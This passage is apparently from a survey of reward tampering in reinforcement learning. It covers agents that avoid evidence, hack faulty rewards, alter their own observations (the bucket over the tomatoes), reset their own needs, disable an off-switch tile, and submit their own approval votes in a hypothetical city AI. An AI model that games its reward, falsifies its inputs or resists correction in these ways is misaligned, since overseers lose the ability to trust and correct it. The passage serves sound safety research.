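But such an agent would usually have no reason to unplug the sensor. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, recall a 1967 result by I. J. Good that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility. If looking up the address were free, for example, it would raise the value of the drone's delivery from 0.5 to 1, and a useless answer would leave it at 0.5. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for agents that can clarify their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, until they realize that the arborist wants the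 seeds and the baker wants the rind. Their model assumes that agents cannot predict which way reflection will shift their values, which is close to Everitt and Hutter's principle. Good's result can fail when an agent deals with other agents, as with the union leader who preferred not to know what the members would accept.

When a design violates the principle, an agent can get more reward by avoiding evidence. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) trained simple agents that choose a career by asking their parents. On a small grid, a would-be banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching some money, a would-be doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent gives the two careers equal weight.

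In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. If it asks, it can earn at most 1. If it doesn't, it still gives "banker" a 50 per cent chance, so it values the money at half of 10, or 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for a step. It therefore takes the money without asking. Under the correct reward function this earns −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Not asking looks better to the agent only because asking would predictably lower its belief in "banker" to zero. An agent that followed the principle would already believe "doctor", since it knows what the answer would be.

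In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walks to the mother and then back to collect the money, for a total of 9.5, although it could have had 9.9 by going straight to the money. The detour is wasteful under either reward function, but the agent needs the mother's answer for the money to count fully.

Armstrong and colleagues extend the principle to many steps. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's choices cannot change what it expects to learn. This stops the agent from pushing its beliefs in a chosen direction, but it can still choose a convenient source. When the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be either career, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects a reward of 5.2, but the true figure is 2.45 if the mother's answer was the one that counted.

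The swapped sensor also becomes more dangerous when the agent can act after learning its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to try to win with the side it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. It still has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But it will now always want its opponent to win, which is much easier to achieve than winning itself.

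Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot affect. One way to do this is to ask the agent to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what people would have written. The drawback is that designers must settle much of this in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

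### A filter on experience

A simpler design would score every possible future by the agent's current beliefs about what is valuable, much as the realistic agent did when it kept its utility function. The agent would gain nothing by steering its later beliefs, but Everitt and Hutter warn that it would also resist learning and might remove its own ability to learn.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a practical learner along these lines in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The learner has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value estimate. When it receives a reward that the model did not predict, it makes two copies of itself and trains only one on the new experience. It then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its current reward model and value estimate. If the copy trained on the experience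 scores lower, the learner discards the experience. The reward model still trains on all the experience the learner keeps, so the way it scores behavior can change gradually.

In one task, the program earns reward for moving a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives 5 points to a program that pushes the box down. A copy trained on the faulty reward pursues the tile and neglects the box, so it scores badly by the standards the program learned before it found the tile. Across seven tasks, four on grids and three with simulated robots, the filtered programs did about as well as programs trained on the true reward, while the unfiltered ones exploited the loopholes.

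One task contains a simple delusion box, a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked there only when the simulation tracked the real tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues supplied that simulation, so the test does not show that an agent could learn the accurate model Hibbard's argument requires. The simulations in the other tasks also used the environment's true rules, except in one test where the box-moving program successfully used a model it had learned.

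The method also needs some initial experience free of reward hacking, much as Everitt and Hutter's needed states with accurate sensors. Without this experience, the filtered program in the box task behaved like an ordinary one. Training it for 300 steps in a version without the faulty tile was enough to prevent hacking in every run. Much of the protection came from this early training, since programs that used a reward model fixed afterward, with no filter, matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter helped most where the fixed model contained errors.

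Discarding experience is a way of avoiding evidence, and it can preserve mistakes as well as good values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing program that circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. If its reward model had already learned to give the bonuses high reward, the filter would let the program keep circling. The filter might also discard new rewards that people introduced to correct the program.

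## When reward depends on need or surprise: does it pay to go without?

A meal is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to one that has just eaten, and people enjoy a success more when they did not expect it. Rewards like these depend on the agent's condition as well as on what it gets. An agent might therefore gain by first making its condition worse, for example by going hungry before a meal or lowering its expectations before a success. Whether it gains depends largely on whether the reward includes a penalty for the time it went without.

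### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of need. An animal's body works best at certain levels of blood sugar, temperature and water, which together make up its set point. The drive $D$ measures how far the animal is from the set point, and the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

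$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

Water therefore brings a positive reward to a thirsty animal and a negative one to an animal that has already had enough.

Each step starts from the drive that the previous step left behind, so the rewards over $n$ steps add up to

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{n-1}-D_n)=D_0-D_n.$$

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (the sum "telescopes"). The total depends only on the animal's drives at the start and the end, and it can never exceed the starting drive, $D_0$.

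In this example with invented numbers, an agent gains nothing by going without, and it gets less reward if it discounts the future. Suppose the agent has a single need and its drive is the need squared. If the need is 0.5, relieving it at once gives a reward of 0.25. If the agent first lets the need rise to 1, the drive rises from 0.25 to 1, which gives a reward of −0.75. Relieving the need then gives a reward of 1, so the total is again 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward counts for only 0.9 and the total drops to 0.15.

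Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. With discounting, the total reward becomes

$$D_0-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2 D_3+\dots\right).$$

The agent cannot change $D_0$, so it can collect more reward only by keeping its later drives low. Without discounting, $1-\gamma$ is zero and the agent has no reason to reduce its drives sooner rather than later. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk over hills between two fixed points, where a later descent makes up for every climb. They suggest that animals discount future reward because an animal that didn't could let its needs grow dangerously large and still collect the same total reward.

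This reward closely resembles the bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell, which never changes which behaviour is best. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions the connection. Written in terms of drive, the bonus is $D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}$, and Keramati and Gutkin's reward differs only in leaving out the discount factor $\gamma$. With the bonus, an agent in the illustration that waited would get $0.25-0.9=-0.65$ and then a discounted 0.9, for a total of 0.25, the same as if it had not waited. An agent with only this bonus would have no reason ever to eat. Leaving out the discount factor amounts to subtracting a tenth of the agent's drive from the bonus for every step on which the need remains.

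An agent under this penalty can still accept discomfort for a good reason. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system clear an infection, so the body spends less time away from its set point overall. Anticipating a disturbance can also move an agent away from its set point. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a distinctive cue before daily injections of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared because the rats learned to warm themselves when the cue came. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats became too warm. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned the same response.

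### When hunger costs nothing

Other models of reward don't penalize an animal for getting hungrier between meals. Keramati and Gutkin list several in which the reward from food grows in proportion to the animal's deprivation. In the simplest, the reward is the animal's need multiplied by how much the meal reduces that need.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a need grows by 0.5 every step and a meal removes all of it. An agent that eats every step earns $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ per step. An agent that eats every second step earns $1\times1=1$ per meal, or 0.5 per step, so eating half as often doubles its average reward. The table gives the average reward per step, without discounting, for three ways of calculating reward.

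| Reward for a meal | Eat every step | Every second step | Every fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need squared, hunger free | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Need itself, hunger free | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Need squared, hunger charged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going without therefore earns the agent more reward under two conditions. The penalty for letting the need rise must be smaller than the later reward for relieving it, and one large relief must earn more than the smaller ones it replaces. The agent must also value future reward enough to wait, but this is a weak requirement. In the first row, eating at every second step beats eating at every step for any discount factor above one third. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent does best by eating only at every fifteenth step. Limiting the need would shorten this wait. With a limit of 1, the agent would gain nothing by waiting longer than two steps.

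The cleaning robot that let dirt build up met both conditions when falls in the reading did not reduce its reward. Its reward grew only in proportion to the improvement, as in the second row, but steady cleaning left no new dirt to earn reward from, so one large clean-up earned more reward than the small ones it replaced. The appetites that Ainslie describes work similarly, since a card player loses little by being kept in suspense, and the suspense makes the win more rewarding.

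An agent that starves itself for this reason is not tampering with its reward, because its needs are real and the reward function measures them correctly. Penalizing increases in need removes the incentive to do this, just as penalizing drops in the reading did for the robot.

### Relief that doesn't happen

The argument that the sum telescopes also assumes that the agent is rewarded for relief only when its need is actually relieved. Keramati and Gutkin think that animals estimate the effect of food and drink from the taste, because digestion is too slow to teach them what to eat. They cite an experiment by McFarland in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth for some animals and straight to the stomach for others. Only the animals that received it by mouth learned to peck the yellow key,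 although the same amount of water in the stomach would have relieved their thirst just as well.

Total reward has no limit if a food's taste overstates how much the food reduces need. Suppose the agent with a need of 0.5 finds a sweetener that tastes as if it would remove the whole need but contains no energy. The first sip gives a reward of 0.25 and leaves the need at 0.5, so every later sip gives 0.25 too. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the appeal of saccharin to this kind of overestimate. An agent that sought out the sweetener because of the false reading would be committing input tampering. An animal that merely likes sweet things gets the same kind of mistaken reward without deliberately exploiting the error.

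Very tasty food may cause a different problem. To model it, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward for each portion, however hungry the animal is. In their simulation, agents with such food ate past the set point and stayed there. The bonus also lets an agent gain reward by creating a need and then relieving it. Emptying the stomach loses exactly as much reward from drive reduction as refilling it gains, so each round leaves the agent with a net gain of $T$. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a forum post, mentions the perhaps apocryphal story that ancient Romans vomited at banquets so that they could eat more. The post describes the cycle of hunger and fullness as one of the brain's main defences against wireheading, though only a partly successful one.

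### Rewarding the agent for surprise

When reward depends on surprise, a low expectation makes a success more rewarding, just as hunger makes a meal more rewarding. The cleaning robot rewarded for beating its forecast gained by expecting too little, but Gershman argues that a more careful measure of surprise resists this kind of self-deception.

Gershman wants a measure that agents could use to choose their own goals. An agent that maximized reward would keep choosing the nearest easy goal, such as solving a maze it had already solved. He therefore replaces the rewards in the agent's total with prediction errors. Once the agent has learned how to reach a goal, reaching it no longer surprises the agent, so it moves on to something it can't yet do.

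The prediction errors telescope in the same way as the drives. If $\hat V$ is the agent's value estimate and $s_0$ is its starting situation,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)\right]=\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\hat V(s_0).$$

The first term on the right averages to $V(s_0)$, the true value of the agent's behavior. The expected prediction error is therefore $V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)$, the true value minus the estimate.

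Gershman gives two reasons why an agent could not easily cheat this measure. If it made everything rewarding, it would soon expect the reward, and the surprise would vanish. If it kept its errors large by learning more slowly, it would choose worse actions and lose value. He also suggests mixing value and surprise, with a weight $\alpha$ on value, so that the agent maximizes

$$V-(1-\alpha)\hat V.$$

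A simple example tests the argument about slow learning. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.9, so its future rewards are worth 10, and it estimates this value correctly. Its expected prediction error is $10-10=0$. If the agent lowers its estimate to 4 and holds it there, each step brings a prediction error of $1+0.9\times4-4=0.6$. The discounted sum of these errors is 6, so the agent gains 6 even though the rewards it receives haven't changed.

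The agent's choices need not get worse either, because subtracting 6 from its estimate for every situation leaves the best situation ranked first. Even if its choices got worse, its score would still rise as long as the true value of its behaviour stayed above 4. The mixed measure makes lowering the estimate less attractive. With $\alpha=0.5$, the cut raises the agent's score from 5 to 8, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 3 in true value for it, rather than up to 6. Only an agent with $\alpha=1$, which ignores surprise, gains nothing. Gershman speculates in a footnote that people may differ in $\alpha$ and so in how prone they are to self-deception.

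His formula assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the errors add up. Under that assumption, an agent that maximizes surprise behaves exactly like one that maximizes value, because the estimate is a constant. The measure is hard to cheat only as long as the agent can't affect the estimate.

A designer could also penalize the agent for lowering its estimate, as drive reduction penalizes rising need. Suppose the agent lowers its estimate from 10 to 4 during a step, and the error for that step compares the new estimate with the old one. The error is then $1+0.9\times4-10=-5.4$. The later errors of 0.6 per step have a discounted total of 6 when they begin, or 5.4 one step earlier, so the overall total is zero. The agent gains from lowering its estimate when the reward leaves out the negative error that the lowering causes.

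Some animals do seem to give up reward for the chance of a signal that reward is coming. In a 1974 experiment by Stephen Kendall, pigeons could choose an option that always led to food or one that led to food half the time. With the uncertain option, coloured lights signalled whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred this option, although it gave them half as much food. When the lights no longer predicted the outcome, the pigeons strongly preferred the certain option. Gershman suggests that the delay between the light and the food makes pigeons underestimate the food, so the signal that it is coming keeps surprising them. Nobody has measured these estimates directly, and the pigeons didn't choose to keep them low.

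Gershman also uses surprise to explain why people prefer payments that rise over time, sometimes even when they get less money in total. Surprise explains this less well, because someone who knows the whole schedule in advance should not be surprised by the rises. The explanation works only if people keep underestimating what they have been promised.

### Learners that get used to things

People soon get used to a better standard of living and begin to want more. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether this helps people to learn, and gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

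$$w_1 r+w_2\,(r-Q)+w_3\,(r-\rho).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $Q$ is what the agent has learned to expect from the action it took, and $\rho$ is a fixed aspiration level. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each part matters. The agents learned from this combined reward, but Dubey and colleagues judged them by the ordinary reward alone. They searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most ordinary reward.

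On a grid of 49 squares, the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it spent on a square with food. With this ordinary reward, the best agents collected an average of 1,322 over 2,500 steps. Agents that compared each outcome with an aspiration of 0.9 collected 2,097. An empty square gave them a reward of −0.9 before weighting, so after one visit they avoided it and tried a new square.

Habituation helped most when the food moved. When it moved every 1,250 steps, agents with the ordinary reward collected 840 over a lifetime of 5,000 steps. Agents that only subtracted their expectations collected 1,483, and those that also had an aspiration level collected 2,846. An ordinary agent learns a very high value for the food square (it approached 100 in a smaller example), so after the food has gone, the agent keeps returning for a long time while the value slowly falls. With both expectations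 and aspirations, the value levelled off at about 1, so the agent soon gave up and looked elsewhere.

Dubey and colleagues treat the combined reward as a crude measure of the agent's happiness. By this measure, the agents that found the most food were moderately unhappy, while agents with very low aspirations were happy but found little. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets $0-(-0.1)=0.1$ before weighting on any empty square. A successful agent with an aspiration of 0.9 gets the same amount, $1-0.9=0.1$, when it is standing on the food. Dubey and colleagues call the first agent "deluded" and expect that it would probably never find the food.

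The designers set these agents' aspiration levels. An agent that could choose its own would get the most reward by setting it as low as possible, and would then have little reason to look for food. The expectation $Q$ is harder to exploit because, like the cleaning robot's forecast, it adjusts to experience unless something stops it.

Some agents went without food even though doing so gained them nothing. On a larger grid, reaching the food sent the agent back to the start. Agents with an aspiration level but no habituation did well at first, but each return lowered the value they assigned to the starting squares, which gave slightly less reward than they aspired to. Eventually some agents lingered near the food, and one of them took three steps to reach it from the square beside it instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this. When an agent expected something bad at the starting squares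 and got nothing, it received a small positive surprise, which kept the value of those squares from falling too far.

### The noisy television

Curiosity is another way to make surprise rewarding. A curious agent tries to predict what it will observe next and earns more reward the worse its prediction was. This encourages it to go where it hasn't been, because its predictions are poor there. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained in 54 simulated environments with no other reward. In three-quarters of the Atari video games, agents with one version of this reward scored more points than a player that pressed buttons at random. They also learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict.

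An agent rewarded for the size of its prediction errors can get stuck watching something that stays unpredictable however long it watches. Suppose a screen shows a random number from 1 to 6 at each step. The best forecast is always 3.5, which is wrong by 1.5 on average, so the agent can collect an average reward of 1.5 per step for as long as it watches. If the numbers were rewards and the agent counted disappointments as negative, as Gershman proposes, its errors would average zero and it would have no reason to keep watching. This would not solve the problem for curiosity about images, because an unexpected image is neither better nor worse than expected.

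Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, a practical version of the detuned television that Orseau's first knowledge-seeker could get stuck watching. Burda and colleagues placed a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although some still got there. The agent controlled the source of its surprise, so it could reward itself without making progress. It kept itself ignorant of the maze to keep watching, but it did not falsify anything.

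*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. One later remedy makes the agent curious only about things its actions can affect, so it ignores a television across the room. This fails if the agent has a remote control. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress, measured as a fall in prediction error over time. Static never becomes more predictable, so watching it brings no reward in the long run.

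A reward for learning progress has the same form as one for drive reduction, with prediction error in place of need. If the agent is penalized for every rise in its error, it gains nothing by forgetting a lesson and learning it again. Without that penalty, it can be rewarded for the same progress repeatedly. Designers might want to remove the penalty because, as *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out, a model's error can rise for a while even though the model is still learning. A reward based on the change in error would wrongly count this as unlearning. Setting such negative rewards to zero would avoid the mistake but would also remove the penalty for forgetting. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* instead measures progress from changes inside the model, and accepts that every such measure is a proxy.

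*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, and proposes another version of learning progress. But the television was more of a distraction than a trap in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), which compares an agent that earns a bonus for novelty with one that practises reaching a goal. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal. Its success rate fell by only about 11 per cent, though, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

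### An agent that can reset its own needs

A reward for reducing a drive should be a poor target for tampering, because the total reward can never exceed the drive's starting level. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this limit protects a learning agent that can set its own needs to zero.

In the main task, the agent had to explore a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. It earned up to 1 for reaching the goal, slightly less if it took longer, and nothing if it didn't get there within 640 steps. Metoyer added three needs, which the agent relieved by seeing new views, picking up the key and operating the door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The agent also earned reward for reducing its drive, which was the sum of the squared needs and so started at $3\times0.25=0.75$. In some runs, one of the agent's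 seven actions also reset all three needs to zero. Resetting them this way is input tampering, because the needs are inputs to the reward function.

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. He used two rates of need growth and switched a rescaling step in the algorithm on or off, giving four settings with 20 runs each. Agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of 20 with it.

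The reward did not favour this behaviour. The agent lost exactly as much reward when its needs grew as it gained when they were relieved, so an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it pressed the reset. Metoyer worked out solutions for 200 layouts of each task, and the best ones with the reset available earned at least 1.46 on every layout. In these solutions, the agent pressed the reset once or twice and then went to the goal. In a simplified grid, pressing the reset added less than 0.05 to the most the agent could earn without it.

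In the delusion-box models, the agent gives up its task because tampering yields more reward. Metoyer's agents gave up their task even though solving it yielded about twice as much. The limit on relief removed the reason to abandon the task, but it didn't ensure that the algorithm would learn to do it.

The trained agents' choices stayed close to random, with an entropy (a measure of randomness) of 1.84 to 1.94 out of a maximum of 1.95. Choosing at random among the seven actions would mean pressing the reset on 14 per cent of steps. Metoyer's agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when they grew fast, so even then they spent most steps on other actions. They usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only about one episode in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the most they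 could get from relief.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and already brings it nearly all the relief available. Most of what it can still learn about the reset is when to press it. A random agent rarely reaches the goal, and the frequent small rewards for relief may obscure the reward for reaching it. The training logs fit this account. Nearly every agent reached the goal by chance, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended in failure, only 7 had begun to learn the task and then declined, while the rest had never learned it.

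Charging for the reset restored the task. The table shows runs of the key-and-door task with slowly growing needs and the rescaling step on.

| Reward and reset | Runs solved, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task and relief, no reset | 20 |
| Task and relief, free reset | 1 |
| Reset costs 0.01 per use | 3 |
| Reset costs 0.1 per use | 20 |
| Reset costs 1 per use | 20 |

The reward for relief helped the agent a lot as long as the agent had to earn it. Once the agent could reset its needs without a penalty, it would have been better off with no reward for relief. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, a random agent would lose about 9 per episode for relief worth at most 0.75, so it had a strong reason to stop. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents cut down to about 27 resets per episode and lost roughly 0.27, but most of them still failed.

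Metoyer had expected the penalty of 0.1 to be too low and predicted that only 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. The results did not support 9 of his 23 predictions, including this one. He had also expected agents to solve the task sooner if their needs grew back, but these agents took slightly longer to solve it for the first time than agents whose needs did not grow back.

Several of the other failed predictions were about agents that repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again to relieve the same need. When needs grew quickly and there was no reset, most agents in the first task did this, including 18 of 20 at one growth rate. This worked badly because the other two needs stayed near their maximum while they relieved one, and at the fastest growth rate these agents lost more than 1 per episode. In the second task, the agents soon stopped dropping and retrieving the key. Metoyer also tried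 a fixed bonus for each pick-up or door movement, with no penalty for undoing it. All 20 agents exploited it, picking up the key about 300 times per episode and earning about 77. Here repetition did increase their reward, as it would for a diner who got the bonus $T$ for every portion.

The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that rewards random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failing agents acted almost at random. He did not check that solving the task earned more reward until after the experiments, and the check assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the real agents saw only part of it. The reset was within reach at every step, so random agents came across it constantly. A reset that took several steps to reach might disrupt learning less, and penalizing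 its use would work only if the designers had already recognized it as tampering.

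## Which parts of the reward process an agent has reason to interfere with

To anticipate tampering, designers need a way to find the parts of the reward process that an agent could gain by changing. Two works from 2017 provided a starting point. One examined how well an agent can do when some of its rewards are wrong, and the other gave learning agents a simple way to falsify what they see.

### Rewards that may be wrong

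In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give every situation a true reward, which the agent never sees, and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. They measure an agent by its regret, or how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

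If the corruption can take any form, no agent can guarantee doing well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen. These could be the true rewards, or the true rewards could be 0 and 0.8, with the sensor reporting 1 minus the true reward. The robot observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards across the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. The paper uses this to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

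An agent can also fail badly if it wants true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence of it. It eventually settles on the observed reward that seems the best sign of high true reward, but a corrupt place may show that same reward. The paper proves that the agent's regret can be close to the maximum even when only two places are corrupt and most places are good. The consistency condition that Everitt and Hutter gave their value learner avoided this problem in their experiment, but that agent knew how each sensor worked.

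One remedy is to let the agent learn what a place is worth without going there. An ordinary agent learns about the shower only in the shower, where its sensor fails. If it can also ask somebody in the kitchen, it can check the reports against each other. If at most $q$ places corrupt the reports the agent receives there, and it gets one report about the shower in each of more than $2q$ places, most of those reports must be right. With one corrupt place, reports from three places are enough. A single report from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, would also be enough.

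The other remedy, quantilisation, needs only the ordinary reward. The agent finds every place where the observed reward is above a threshold and picks one at random. If at most 0.1 per cent of places are corrupt and good places are common, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

The paper tests quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, goal tiles are worth 0.9, and the rest are worth 0.1. With four goal tiles, an ordinary Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but truly earned 0.009, while quantilising agents truly earned between 0.67 and 0.77. In theory they should earn about that much, since picking evenly among four good tiles and one bad one gives 0.72. With a single goal tile, an even pick should give 0.45, but the agents earned 0.38, 0.13 or 0.05, depending on the threshold. All three thresholds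 allow the same two tiles, so the threshold should have made no difference, and the paper does not explain why it did. The experiment therefore supports quantilisation mainly where good options outnumber corrupt ones.

All these results assume that the agent cannot change the corruption function. The robot can walk into the shower, but it cannot break its sensor anywhere else. The paper leaves open the question of the delusion box, which an agent programs for itself.

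### The tomatoes and the bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which includes the whisky test, also has a test in which an agent can alter its own observations. The agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent. When the agent stands on one particular tile, a bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered. A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that are actually watered.

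A plant left alone for 20 steps has a 46 per cent chance of drying out, so an agent without the bucket on has to keep walking and will often see a dry plant. With the bucket on, the agent gets the maximum reward at every step without moving.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering, so they earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers ran each program 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so their results show what a successful learner does but don't measure how often a learner fails to discover the bucket.

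The paper acknowledges that the test may seem unfair, because the agent cannot tell from its rewards whether the bucket is a trick or, say, a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. It needs either another source of information or a different objective.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

In a 2019 paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna drew the reward process as a causal influence diagram to find out which objectives would help. A causal influence diagram has nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are the quantities it tries to maximize, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing directly affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

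A diagram for the cleaning robot would contain at least three paths from its action to its reward:

- action → floor → camera reading → reward
- action → camera reading → reward
- action → reward function → reward

An agent has reason to change a part of the reward process only if its decisions can affect that part and that part can affect its reward. If the part affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent has reason to change it only to become better informed, as when it switches on a light. If the part can affect the reward without going through those decisions, Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to change it a tampering incentive.

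The floor is also on a path from action to reward, and the robot is supposed to change the floor. So the designers still have to decide which parts of the diagram should be off limits. For the robot, the second path is input tampering and the third is reward-function tampering.

A path is necessary for an incentive, but not sufficient. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward everywhere has nothing to gain by changing it. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove unwanted paths, because they expect a capable enough agent to get around encryption or physical barriers.

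### Judging the future by today's reward function

Their main example is a game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step it gets 1 for every diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for every rock there. These two values are stored on two tiles of the grid, and the agent can reverse the sign of either by stepping on its tile. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the intended reward is 0. If the agent has stepped on the rock tile, it gets 2 instead, so an ordinary reward-seeker gets the most reward by reversing that sign and then pushing every rock and diamond it can into the goal area.

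The first design principle removes this attraction by having the agent use its current reward function to score every imagined future, as the realistic and ignorant chess agents did. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for the Gödel machine. The current function gives 0 to a future with a diamond and a rock in the goal area and 1 to a future with only the diamond, however the tiles are set by then. The later reward function no longer directly affects what the agent tries to maximize.

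The agent must be able to evaluate its reward function on situations it has not visited. Learning to predict reward from experience is not an adequate substitute, because if the agent steps on the tiles by accident a few times, a good prediction model will learn that reversing the rock's sign leads to high reward. An agent that plans with that model will then reverse the sign on purpose.

Designers must still choose between those two kinds of agent. The realistic one, which plans for later changes in its reward function, will avoid the tiles and guard against accidents and attackers, but it will also resist correction.

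The ignorant agent, which disregards changes to its reward function, has no reason to resist correction. But if a tile that reverses its goal lies on its shortest route, it will walk over the tile and then pursue the opposite goal. It may also do things that a later correction cannot undo. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It predicts that people will want only a million diamonds and will change its reward function once that number is reached, but it starts the process anyway.

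The gridworld tests show a similar trade-off in learning programs. Q-learning drank the whisky because it ignored later changes in its own behaviour, but ignoring them helped in Leike and colleagues' off-switch test. In that test, a tile in a corridor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the attempt, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its own behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow with Q-learning was indifferent to being stopped, but only if the code had it learn from the action it actually took rather than the one it had tried to take.

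### Protecting the feedback

People often train a reward function with feedback while the agent is already acting, which gives the agent another way to change the function. The 2019 version of the tampering paper treats this as a third kind of tampering and describes a hypothetical AI that runs a city according to residents' votes on a website. The AI discovers that it can submit votes itself and soon approves everything it does.

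An appendix contains a small version of rocks and diamonds with feedback. The user wants diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent this. The agent has two actions left. It succeeds 25 per cent of the time when it tries to collect a diamond and always succeeds when it tries to collect a rock. It can also consult a fool, who always says that the user wants rocks. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it collects the item named in the latest feedback.

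Trying for a diamond twice has an expected reward of $0.25+0.25=0.5$. Asking the fool first earns nothing, but collecting a rock on the second action then earns 1, so an ordinary agent asks the fool. The advantage grows with the number of actions. With ten actions, the agent would expect 2.5 from trying for diamonds every time, or 9 from asking the fool and then collecting rocks.

| How the agent scores a plan | Try for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then take a rock |
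|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | 0.5 | 1 |
| By the feedback it has now, ignoring later changes | 0.5 | 0 |
| By what it infers the user wants | 0.5 | 0 |
| By the feedback it would have had under a safe policy | 0.5 | 0 |

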